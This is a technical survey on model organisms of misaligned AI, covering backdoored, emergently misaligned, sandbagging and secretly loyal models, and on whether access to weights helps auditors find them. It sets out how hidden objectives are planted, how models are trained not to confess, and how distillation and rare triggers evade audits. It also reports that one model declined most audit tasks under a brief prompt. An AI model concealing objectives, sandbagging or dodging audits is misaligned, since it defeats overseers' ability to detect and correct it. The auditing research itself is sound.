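A control model should get the same training, minus the part meant to instill the property. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and controls on a parallel set answered with secure code. Without a matched control, it's easy to attribute a result to the wrong cause. *Position* (2026) reports that after a model was trained on harmless aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of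 its coherent answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Some studies of deliberately harmful data report rates no higher than that.

The researcher also has to choose between full fine-tuning and a LoRA adapter. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, a rank-32 adapter has

$$32 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 262{,}144$$

trainable numbers, or 1.6% of the full matrix's 16.8 million. At 16 bits each, they take up about half a megabyte instead of 34.

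The choice between low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning can determine whether the model organism has the property at all. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, used both methods to train Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. With low-rank adapters, 3.4% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. The two methods also moved the model's activations in opposite directions along an axis that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. The effect of the method depends on the data, however, because full fine-tuning on bad medical advice caused broad misalignment, in about 22% of answers. The study covers one model family, and some of its results come from a single training run.

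### Checking that the property is there

Researchers measure how often the model shows the behaviour on prompts with the trigger and on matched prompts without it. A high rate with the trigger isn't enough to show that the trigger causes the behaviour, because the model may show it all the time.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that, apart from its trained property, a model organism should stay close to its base model in knowledge, chat quality, reasoning text and activations. They checked 80 published organisms that follow a hidden rule when answering questions such as whether to buy a car. The organisms' chat quality was 86% of the base model's, and they scored only 47% for natural reasoning text. Some had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", so they gave no explanation when asked to explain a decision.

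Some published model organisms barely show the behaviour they were trained to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the trigger prompts and clearly more often than the untrained model. If a detection method fails on the other six, the cause may be the models' training rather than the method.

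Hidden knowledge is especially hard to verify because a model organism may not have the knowledge it is meant to hide. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) compared organisms meant to conceal their ability to find difficult software vulnerabilities. None could fully describe those vulnerabilities when it was supposed to, partly because the base model couldn't reliably find them either.

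The last step is a blind test, in which the investigator doesn't know the property. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI agent up to 25,000 tokens to question a model, then ten guesses at its property. A separate model compared the guesses with the right answer. They ran this test 16 times for each organism and set of tools. With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Szablewski and colleagues also measured false positives for some methods by scoring each organism's results against the other organisms' behaviours.

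### The main families of organisms

Backdoored models were among the early examples. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave deceptively when a trigger appeared and found that the behaviour could survive safety training. Wang and colleagues recount that Hubinger's team also tested the models with and without the trigger and checked their general abilities.

The insecure-code models attracted attention because the researchers had trained them only to write insecure code, but their answers to unrelated questions changed too. The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, and it gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. Some answers said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions, while GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time after the same kind of training. Betley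 and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

In control experiments, training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a purpose such as teaching. The researchers suggest that the effect depends on the intent the training examples imply.

GPT-4o's weights are closed, so in 2025 other researchers built small model organisms from open-weight models. According to a summary by Betley and colleagues, they trained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and a single rank-one adapter was enough to produce the misalignment.

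A rank-one adapter is useful because it adds a single direction, the row $B$, scaled at each token by a single number, $xA$. A researcher can record that number to see when the adapter is active. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) applied this idea to a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason. Its adapter produced 448 such numbers per token, and they were about as easy to interpret as MLP neurons.

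These organisms are cheap to make. For a similar set with rank-32 adapters, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports 20 to 75 minutes per model on one GPU, which would cost at most about $2.50 at $2 per GPU-hour. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports making models flatter users with only about 20 examples. Each of its organisms of up to 20 billion parameters was trained with five random seeds, but those with 70 billion were trained with only one because more would have been too expensive.

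It's less clear how emergent misalignment changes with scale. The 2025 work found higher rates in larger models, except in the Gemma family. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of behaviour in eight open models and found no clear relationship between size and overall susceptibility. However, it used only one training seed for each combination of model and dataset.

The suites released in 2026 contain many organisms with known differences in how researchers trained them:

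| Suite | Base models | Planted behaviours | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench | Llama 3.3 70B | 14, including flattery, secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation | 56 |
| Model Organism Lottery | OLMo-2 1B and Gemma 3 1B | False baking facts, a preference for Italian food, and submarines | 61, plus 96 trained on other organisms' outputs |
| Clinical suite | Llama 3.1 8B | Medical answers biased by a patient's sex, age or race | 163 that showed the bias reliably enough to audit |

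AuditBench has four models for each behaviour, combining two kinds of training data (documents and demonstrations) with two ways of training the model not to confess. Before the training against confession, the models often confessed to their behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy. This training lowered the rate, but models trained on documents still confessed more often than those trained on demonstrations.

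### Subtracting the weights

The most direct way to study an organism is to subtract the original weights from the new ones. For the two-by-three layer, one training step on the token $(2, 1)$ gives

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 & 0 & 0.4 \\ -0.1 & 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Singular value decomposition finds one part, with a strength of 0.5. Its input direction is $(0.89, 0.45)$, which is the training token scaled to length one, and its output direction is $(-0.45, 0, 0.89)$. Someone who had never seen the training data could therefore tell which input the layer had learned from and how its response had changed. Real fine-tuning adds up many such steps, so each direction mixes many examples.

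*Watch the Weights* (2025) detects backdoors by checking whether a prompt's activations align unusually strongly with the strongest directions in the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights. It caught the triggers in all five backdoored models from one earlier collection. When the researchers decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the originals, the method still worked perfectly on two of the models, but it caught only 41% of trigger prompts on another and under 7% on the remaining two. The method therefore needs the earlier checkpoint as well as the final weights to work reliably.

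*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) takes the matrices that write to the residual stream, finds the four strongest output directions in each weight difference, and lists the tokens that each direction makes more or less likely. This can reveal a backdoor without running any prompts. But the method can't detect fine-tuning that changed only the matrices that read from the residual stream, such as an attention head's query and key matrices.

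### Comparing activations on unrelated text

A change to the weights also shifts the activations, often even on text that has nothing to do with the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text and averaged the differences at the first five tokens:

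$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } \left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\right)$$

Here $h_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ in the middle layer. The researchers translated the average difference into tokens. They also added a scaled version of it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate the change. With this addition, for example, a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks when they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

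They tested this on 33 organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that saw the results and could send five prompts identified at least the broad subject of training for 91% of organisms, and most of the details for 30%. The best agent without the activation results reached 39% and 1%, even with 50 prompts. This is strong evidence that the differences contain information that ordinary questioning doesn't reveal. The method needs only read access to activations and write access for the exaggeration, but it needs both kinds of access for two models, or a holder who runs both models.

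### Training a model to describe its own weight change

Goel and colleagues' Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT) trains a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about how it has changed. The procedure has three steps:

1. Make thousands of organisms from one base model, each with a different known change $\Delta W_i$.
2. Train one adapter $AB$ so that, when added to any of them, the model gives the right description $y_i$ in answer to a fixed question $q$.
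3. Add the adapter to an organism that it has never been trained on, and ask the same question.

For each weight matrix, the training objective is to choose $A$ and $B$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P\left(y_i \mid q;\ W + \Delta W_i + AB\right)$$

Goel and colleagues made 4,760 organisms, each of which refers to a secret topic when the prompt starts with a particular code. One talks about basketball, for instance, if the user's message begins with a code starting with 432. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these and tested it on the rest, without using the codes. They also made organisms trained on news stories, and asked for the headline behind the stories. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

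| Method | Finding the secret topic | Finding the headline |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the organism directly | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Adapter trained on secret topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |

Each adapter works very well on the kind of change it was trained on and hardly at all on the other, so an auditor would need to know roughly what kind of change to expect. The topic adapter still revealed the hidden topic when the trigger was new, scoring over 4.5 when an invisible character replaced the code. But when the researchers trained DIT adapters to report the trigger itself, they found none of the 100 correct codes in any of five models.

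### Organisms may be too easy to read

Most model organisms learn one narrow thing at the end of training, whereas a real model's flaws may come from a much broader mixture of data. If narrow training leaves unusually obvious traces, a method could do well on model organisms and fail on real models.

Minder and colleagues raise this objection to their own results. They found that broad chat training left few traces or none. They also replaced only the component of the fine-tuned models' activations along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's. The three models they tested then did worse on the fine-tuning data, but two of them did better on ordinary text. The traces therefore look like overfitting, as when a model trained only on documents about cakes learns to represent cakes even when the text is about something else.

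Mixing in one ordinary document for every ten about the planted facts greatly weakened the traces, and with equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the subject. But some models also learned the planted facts less well, so the traces may have weakened partly because the behaviour was weaker.

Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this by matching how often different versions of an organism showed the behaviour, usually to within six percentage points. They then used activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, to test the effect of equal mixing. Across eight comparisons, mixing made the behaviour harder to find in two, easier in two, and about as hard to find in four. Adding ordinary data therefore doesn't guarantee a more realistic test.

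The researchers also tried adding the property earlier in training. Because OLMo is fully open, they could alter some of the pairs of better and worse answers from its post-training and rerun that whole stage. The resulting model organisms were usually among the hardest for activation oracles and steering to expose. This approach changes only one stage near the end of training, so it provides little evidence about properties that form during pretraining.

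Distillation made model organisms even harder to interpret. The researchers had an organism write answers, then trained a clean model with a different architecture on them. At matched behaviour rates, activation oracles identified the property 16.3% of the time in the distilled models, compared with 41.1% in organisms trained directly. This is probably because the new model learns from ordinary-looking answers and never sees the unusual documents used to train the first one.

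Unrealistic training can also hide a property by damaging the model. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of these organisms, the ones that had kept more of the base model's knowledge were easier to read (correlation 0.76) with the logit lens, which converts activations directly into tokens. In the clinical suite, the relationship depended on the bias. For race, more capable organisms revealed more, while for sex, those with better chat quality revealed less.

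Wang and colleagues recommend scaling an adapter down after training, which moves the model back towards its base:

$$W + q\,AB, \qquad 0 \le q \le 1$$

In one organism with an age bias, reducing $q$ to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent as before, while knowledge and reasoning text moved closer to normal. The researchers advise against mixing in chat data by default, because it made the model's reasoning text less natural in all six of their comparisons. Minder and colleagues instead advise mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. The clinical organisms had almost no readable activation traces to begin with, so mixing could remove little.

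These tests all concern activations, but LoRA also restricts weight differences. A rank-32 adapter changes each matrix in at most 32 independent directions, while full fine-tuning can change all 4,096. A method that looks for a few strong directions may therefore do better on LoRA organisms than on real post-training. Goel and colleagues found that adapters trained to describe rank-one weight changes also described higher-rank ones well. These adapters still worked well on full fine-tuning for Gemma3-4B, but less well for Qwen3-4B. The planted behaviour was just as narrow in every case, however, so these results address only the part of the objection about rank.

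The results support using model organisms to rule out methods. A method that can't find a strong, verified behaviour when the original model is available for comparison is unlikely to find a subtle one without it. Success is weaker evidence that a method works, but the evidence is stronger if the method succeeds on organisms trained in several ways, including distillation.

### Making an organism through a training API

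Researchers can make a model organism without holding the model's weights. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o without its weights by sending their data to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI ran the training. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) also used the insecure-code data to make a misaligned GPT-4.1.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. It says that organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access in May 2026, and that the remaining customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027. A customer posting in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* listed only GPT-4.1 models as options for training on examples, and only o4-mini for reinforcement learning. Existing model organisms will also become unavailable, because a fine-tuned model shuts down with its base model. Those based on GPT-4o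 and GPT-4.1 shut down on 14 January 2027, although OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for longer.

The company Thinking Machines lists open-weight models with 1 billion to over 1 trillion parameters for its training service, Tinker. Customers can train these models with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes how the service handles the GPUs and checkpoints. In July 2026 the company added its own model, Inkling, whose full weights are also public, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

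| | OpenAI's fine-tuning service | Tinker |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Closed | Public |
| What the customer gets | A hosted model to query | Trained weights to download |
| How to study the internals | No access | Run the trained weights with the public base model |

Tinker lets researchers train models without their own GPUs, but it doesn't replace access to closed weights, because its base models are ones anyone can already download. OpenAI's service allowed researchers to make organisms without access to the weights, but not to study what changed inside them. That is why research on the GPT-4o organisms revealed so much about behaviour, while research on the mechanism relied on open models. Drake and Eberstadt, for example, added a misalignment direction from one Qwen model to another's activations, which raised the rate of misaligned answers to 2.8%, compared with 1.1% for random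 directions.

The steps of an organism study therefore need different kinds of access:

| Step | What it does to the model | Possible substitute for holding the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Train an organism or its control | Changes the weights | Training API |
| Check the behaviour | Reads outputs | None needed |
| Distil a harder organism | Trains a second model on the first one's answers | Training API |
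| Plant the property earlier in training | Retrains from an old checkpoint | A job run by the developer |
| Subtract and decompose the weights | Reads both sets of weights | The adapter file, or a job run by the holder |
| Compare activations | Reads activations from both models | Activation API |
| Train a DIT adapter | Trains across thousands of altered models | A training service that can stack adapters |

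The limited-parameter study trained a small number of the suspect model's parameters to bring out its hidden behaviour, and this worked on all seven of the model organisms that had passed its checks. In principle, an outsider could also detect some hidden behaviour this way through an API that allows further training of an existing model.

A closed developer could close much of the remaining gap without releasing its base model. If it returned the adapter file, the customer could find the singular values and directions of the weight change, but would still need the developer to translate those directions into tokens, which requires the unembedding matrix. For Minder and colleagues' method, the developer could run both models and return the five average differences. At a width of 4,096, these contain 20,480 numbers, less than a tenth as many as a rank-32 adapter for one matrix.

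## What weight access has added to audits

An audit is a search for hidden or unintended behaviour by people who don't know in advance what they will find. Researchers can use model organisms to score these searches and test whether auditors with access to the weights find more than auditors without it. A clear test would vary only weight access, but the best-known study changed several things at once.

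### An auditing game with four teams

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective, and four teams that knew nothing about it tried to find it. The objective was to exploit biases in reward models, the models that score answers during reinforcement learning. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe three stages of training:

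1. The model trained on synthetic documents about 52 reward-model biases, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate. This stage imitated extra pretraining.
2. It learned to imitate answers that exploited the biases, and reinforcement learning then rewarded it for exploiting them. The researchers kept five biases out of this stage to test whether the model would also exploit biases it had only read about.
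3. It trained to resist attempts to make it reveal the objective.

One of the 52 biases was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit flaws in this kind of training, so hiding the objective was one way to pursue it.

Three of the four teams succeeded. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite the game as evidence for deeper access, because the team that had only an API failed. But the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the game filled only two of four possible cells:

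| | With training data | Without training data |
|---|---|---|
| **With weights** | Three teams, all successful | No team |
| **API only** | No team | One team, unsuccessful |

Access to the training data may have mattered more than access to the weights. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that the teams' success relied heavily on samples of the training data, though they could also use behavioural tests and interpretability tools. The interpretability work relied on a sparse autoencoder, which finds features in activations and was trained partly on the synthetic documents. An activation API and a sample of the data could have supplied both the interpretability evidence and the evidence from the training data.

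Queries may still be able to reveal the objective, even though the API team failed to find it. Marks and colleagues had the model continue a passage that described "the assistant" in the third person, and 11.4% of the continuations revealed information about reward-model biases. At that rate, 20 samples have a 91% chance of containing at least one clue. The auditor would still have to recognise it, and would need an API that accepts text outside the usual chat format.

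This route may not work against better concealment. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the organism from Llama 3.3 70B, and after the third stage the same trick almost never worked. They found a sparse-autoencoder feature that was active when the model exploited a bias, but they didn't run a game, so they don't know whether the feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

Unlike human teams, AI agents can play the same auditing game more than once. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that agents with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved this game 13% of the time, or 42% when the researchers combined findings from many runs. These agents also had several kinds of access at once.

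### Changing only the auditor's tools

AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, came closer to a controlled comparison. The same AI agent investigated the same 56 model organisms with different tools, so a difference in success must come from the tools.

The best addition to ordinary chat was text completion, in which the suspect model continues raw text, combined with a second AI model that writes many varied prompts. This raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. Without the second model, the rate stayed at about 35%, mainly because the agent seldom used the text completion tool and used it badly. Both versions have the same access to the suspect model, so the 23-point gap comes entirely from the tool's design.

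In AuditBench, the tools that used the model's internals did worse than the best black-box tools. On the easiest group of organisms, they averaged 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone. On organisms with stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than without them. Sometimes the agent got relevant evidence from a tool but failed to form the right hypothesis. But all of these tools read or changed activations, so AuditBench doesn't test methods that analyze the weights themselves.

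In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), some models deliberately did badly on tests, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access wasn't enough to audit them. The paper recommends training a suspect model further, which changes its weights, to bring out its real ability, but warns that this method can produce false positives.

### Language models that read raw weights

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could read and edit the weights of small networks. They called this weight-space programming. If a language model could do this for large networks, an auditor with the weights might find problems in a network without running it.

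*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) lists the results the MIT team reported for Astra. From raw numbers alone, Astra named the game each of four networks played and the shape each of three image generators drew. It also repaired a simulated car's driving network by changing 3.5% of the network's weights. For three small language models, it named the training language and found the attention heads that copy text, the kind of analysis researchers do by hand with QK and OV circuits.

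One of the tests was a small audit in which Astra had to identify which of two versions of Gemma 3 270M flattered its users. It failed in all four attempts using the weights alone, but succeeded on all three pairs when it could also read activations, in the form of attention patterns on prompts it had written.

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended the work in a three-day sprint at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra again named the right game in all 12 runs. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, Astra did no better than chance. Its answers therefore depended on how the weights were arranged, so it was not simply guessing from the list of popular games.

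Most of the information came from the input layer. The games take place on a 10-by-10 grid, and each first-layer weight corresponds to a known cell and kind of object. A cell that is always zero adds nothing to the weight gradient, so its weights stay near their small starting values. The first layer therefore records where objects appeared during training. A person can also see the paddle in Breakout or the maze in Pac-Man in a heatmap of weight sizes.

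The researchers then trained networks on games of their own, including a version of Whac-A-Mole. Astra found all nine holes in every run, but it wrongly inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it. The player actually has to stand there and choose "do nothing". Getting this wrong is a serious weakness for auditing, which is mostly about what a model does.

Goworek and colleagues also tested auditing directly. They trained language models with 190 million parameters, some of which produced gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra received the weights of a clean model and a poisoned one as text files, couldn't run any code, and had to say which was poisoned. In other tests it compared two adapters for a larger model. The last column gives the probability of doing at least as well by guessing:

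| Which one is harmful? | Correct answers | By guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned by fine-tuning at the end | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Adapter that made the model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger | 30 of 64 | 73% |

No run found the trigger or described the harmful behaviour. In the first test, Astra noticed that a few rarely used tokens had trained embeddings in one model and untouched ones in the other. It took these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary.

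The first test was also easier than it looks because the researchers had trained the poisoned model separately from the start, so it differed from the clean one everywhere. The model poisoned at the end was the clean model with a little extra training, which is closer to what an attacker would produce. In both tests, Astra had a clean model for comparison and knew that one of the two was poisoned, while real auditors often have neither advantage.

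*Weight Oracles* (2026) points to the same weakness in a language model trained to read weights. The model flags small backdoored transformers by signs such as unusually large value and output matrices, but it missed a backdoor that barely changed the weights, and small weight changes can still cause dangerous behaviour.

### The replication with Claude

Kundu repeated all eight of the original experiments with Claude Opus 5.5, adding scoring rules fixed in advance and untrained networks as controls. His game-playing networks read the game console's memory, which has no spatial layout, so Claude couldn't use heatmaps. It still named three of the four games, in 14 of 20 attempts, and recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained.

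Claude based other answers on what it expected. It said "English" in all 15 runs where the task was to name a language model's training language, although only one of the three models had trained on English.

Claude identified the flattering Gemma model from its weights in all six runs, a task Astra had failed. Claude could run code on the weights, and it had the embedding matrix and vocabulary, which let an auditor translate directions into tokens. This is the best result so far for weight-based auditing of a language model. Random guessing would get all six right only 1.6% of the time, but the model is small and the question had only two possible answers.

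According to the original study, Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, which tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space, by changing 0.016% of its weights. The model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Claude used a different method to raise the same model's score from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%. It scaled the final normalisation, which has the same effect as raising the sampling temperature, and adjusted the logits of the word "Wait" and the marker that ends the model's reasoning. A provider could let users make much the same changes through temperature and logit settings, without giving them the weights.

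Large models have too many weights for a language model to read as text, so auditors have to run code on the weights instead. In Kundu's cheapest format, each weight took about 2.6 tokens, so a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 84 billion. Even if a language model could accept that much text, reading it once would cost roughly $330,000 at the prices he paid.

### Audits from predictions alone

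In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) separated the ability to run code from access to the weights. They trained networks to predict death after a brain haemorrhage from simulated patient records, and planted a known relationship in most of them. Astra then worked under three conditions: with the weights as text and no tools, with a calculator that held the weights, or with a calculator that returned only the network's predictions.

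They also trained one network on records that undercounted deaths among women farmers over 65, about 4% of the patients. Astra had to find the group whose risk the network underestimated.

| What Astra had | Relationships found in 3,457-weight networks | Biased group found |
|---|---|---|
| Weights as text | 4 of 6 | 2 of 3 |
| Calculator with weights | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Calculator with predictions only | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |

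For these results, the system instruction told Astra to make reasonable choices and answer. With only a one-sentence instruction and no tools, Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, so a weak prompt could have made weight access look even less useful than it was.

The calculator improved the results, and adding the weights brought no measurable further improvement, even for the largest networks, which had 38,401 weights. A simple script that used only predictions also found the biased group in under a second, although it put the age limit at 70 and its designers knew roughly what to look for. Only the repair task required the weights, because Astra had to return an edited network, and Astra did worst on it.

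In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models trained on real data from a large stroke trial. Astra found the flaw from predictions alone in 69 of 72 runs. Liu and Yang also gave Astra the weights of two networks without flaws, which hardly changed how well its description matched the network ($R^2$ of 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without).

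The flaws were large, though, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. Astra missed only one flaw, the smallest reversed effect. It also reported many minor problems, and 60% of the reports the researchers could check failed their test.

### Few inputs and rare triggers

Networks like these are ideal for querying because they have few inputs. One relationship that Liu and Yang planted raised a patient's log-odds of death only when two laboratory values were both high:

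$$1.6\,\sigma(l_5)\,\sigma(l_8), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(x-5)}}$$

To find it, an auditor can hold the other inputs fixed and ask for four predictions, with each value set to 2 or 8:

$$f(8,8) - f(8,2) - f(2,8) + f(2,2)$$

The result is zero if the two inputs contribute separately, and 1.58 for the planted relationship. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, so testing every pair at four predictions each takes 760 predictions, which a computer can make in a fraction of a second. The network's size hardly matters because the auditor is exploring its inputs.

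Querying works less well for a flaw that appears on few inputs. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained small networks to check radiotherapy requests against four written rules, and planted flaws in 18 of the networks. Three of these 18 had a hidden trigger that made them approve requests with a missing structure if the tumour target's volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

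The volume ranges from 80 to 400, and 20% of the researchers' random test requests had a missing structure, so about one random request in 400 meets both conditions. In the study's black-box audits, Claude Opus 5.5 could send 150 requests. If it chose them at random, it would have a 31% chance of sending at least one that meets both conditions. It would do much better with Liu and Yang's calculator, which accepts thousands of inputs at a time.

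Claude could also read the weights of these networks without tools. It named the broken rule in all 15 networks with an ignored rule or a shifted threshold, but in only one of the three with a trigger. Black-box testing found ignored rules and shifted thresholds faster. Reading the weights was also a poor way to confirm that a network had no flaw, since Claude cleared only two of five healthy networks without being forced to answer.

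Triggers are much harder to find in text. If the trigger is an arbitrary sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{20}$ possibilities, and trying them all would take about three million years at a million queries per second. Auditors can guess at meaningful triggers, but even a correct guess may not be enough. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models that secretly favoured a particular person or organisation. When auditors didn't know whom the models favoured, five black-box techniques detected nothing in any of them, even if the auditors knew what activated the loyalty.

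Rare triggers are therefore the best argument for giving auditors the weights, because a trigger's effect must be in the weights even if no one types the trigger. But an auditor with the weights won't necessarily find a trigger that queries missed, and so far such auditors have rarely found triggers. Even *Watch the Weights*, the detection method from the previous section, catches a trigger only when a prompt contains it.

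### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues asked whether an auditor can make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. They represented the auditor by a probe, a small neural network trained to do the audit, and varied three resources:

- access $\ell$, which starts with the model's final output, then adds its logits or word probabilities, then its hidden layers one at a time from the last to the first
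- data $n$, the number of queries
- compute $p$, the number of parameters in the probe

$P(\ell, n, p)$ is the best score among several probe designs trained for each combination. Combinations with the same score lie on a level curve. If an auditor can reach the same accuracy with 100 queries using only the outputs or 40 queries using the logits, access to the logits saves 60 queries in that audit.

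| Audit | Models | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect when a developer returns the response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access, especially to early hidden layers |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first step into the hidden layers |

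The second result makes sense because early layers stay close to the input, so a substituted input should leave obvious traces there. On kinds of lies the probe hadn't trained on, further access sometimes made the results worse, but a larger probe still helped.

This is useful evidence against assuming that each added level of access is worth the same. It is little evidence about weights, however, because the highest level tested was access to the activations of the first hidden layer. The probes never received a weight matrix, ran a model with altered weights or trained one further. They also covered a narrow range of compute. The largest had 200,000 parameters, far fewer than even a small weight-based analysis of a language model involves.

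### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies compares auditors of one large model who differ only in whether they have its weights. A researcher could run that comparison on organisms built from a model such as the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose released checkpoints and data would also make it possible to plant some behaviours before the end of training. The same AI agent would investigate each organism under three kinds of access:

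| Group | Access |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Chat, text completion and log-probabilities |
| Activations | The same, plus read and write access to activations and their gradients between blocks |
| Weights | The same, plus the final weights and tools for analysing, altering and training them |

Comparing the last two groups would isolate the effect of having the weights. The hooks have to stay between blocks so that the activations group can't recover the weights. The agents need to work offline because Olmo's weights are public and any of them could download them. Every group should have the same limits on tokens, queries and GPU time, since Liu and Yang's results show how easily gains from computing power can be mistaken for gains from access.

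The effect of training data should be tested separately, by running every group both with and without samples of the data. This would cover the two combinations of model access and data access missing from Marks and colleagues' game. Either every group or no group should get the original model from before the behaviour was planted, and any group that gets it should have its usual kind of access.

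Some organisms should have a planted behaviour that appears in ordinary conversation, some should have one with a rare trigger, and some should have nothing planted, as controls to show how often each auditing group raises a false alarm. Each group should get separate scores for saying that something is wrong, describing the behaviour and finding the trigger, because Astra could sometimes do the first without the other two.

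Tool quality is the hardest thing to keep equal between groups. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues set aside some model organisms for developing tools. A comparison of access levels could do the same and give each group equal development time. Otherwise a black-box tool might beat a weight-based one, or the reverse, because it was better built and not because of the access it had.

The experiment would also need more organisms than AuditBench has. Suppose 20% of all organisms are solved only by the weights group and 5% only by the activations group. Detecting that difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 85 organisms if both groups audit each one, or about 173 per group if they audit different ones. Repeated runs on one organism can't replace new organisms. In Liu and Yang's stroke study, the three runs on each model always agreed about whether the planted flaw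 was there, so the 72 runs gave no more information on that question than 24 would have.

The full experiment would audit each of the 85 organisms and 85 controls with three kinds of access under two data conditions, for a total of 1,020 audits. At 10 GPU-hours per audit and $2 per GPU-hour, the computing would cost about $20,000, excluding the cost of the AI agent and of training the organisms.

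## Choosing an access arrangement for a weight-based study

Anyone can download Olmo 3, so researchers can study its weights without asking permission. To study a closed model's weights, they have to agree with its developer on who runs the analysis, where it runs and what may leave the server. These terms are negotiable because a method can require information in the weights, or computation with changed weights, without requiring the researcher to have a copy.

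Access arrangements differ in which methods they allow, what could leak, who pays for the computing, and how an outsider can tell that the developer supplied the right model.

### Weights on the researcher's own machine

With public weights, researchers can use every method that works on a finished model, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are public. After publication, nothing more can leak. Researchers pay for their own GPUs. To show which model they analysed, they can publish the weight file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit.

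With public checkpoints and training data, researchers can also compare checkpoints and rerun parts of training. Releasing the data may expose private or copyrighted text. Researchers still pay for computing. Estimating the LLC once for each of Pythia-6.9B's 154 checkpoints would take about 540 GPU-hours, or $1,080 at $2 per GPU-hour. The data also let researchers check a model's identity more rigorously, by resuming training from one checkpoint and seeing whether the loss follows the expected path to the next.

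A developer could instead hand over a copy of the model under contract. The researcher could run anything on it in private, but the whole model could leak. A 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and even a trillion-parameter model fits on a portable drive. Penalties in the contract wouldn't recover a stolen copy. The researcher would also have to pay for GPUs and secure storage, and compare the copy's answers with the public service's to check that they are the same model.

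### Weights on the developer's machines

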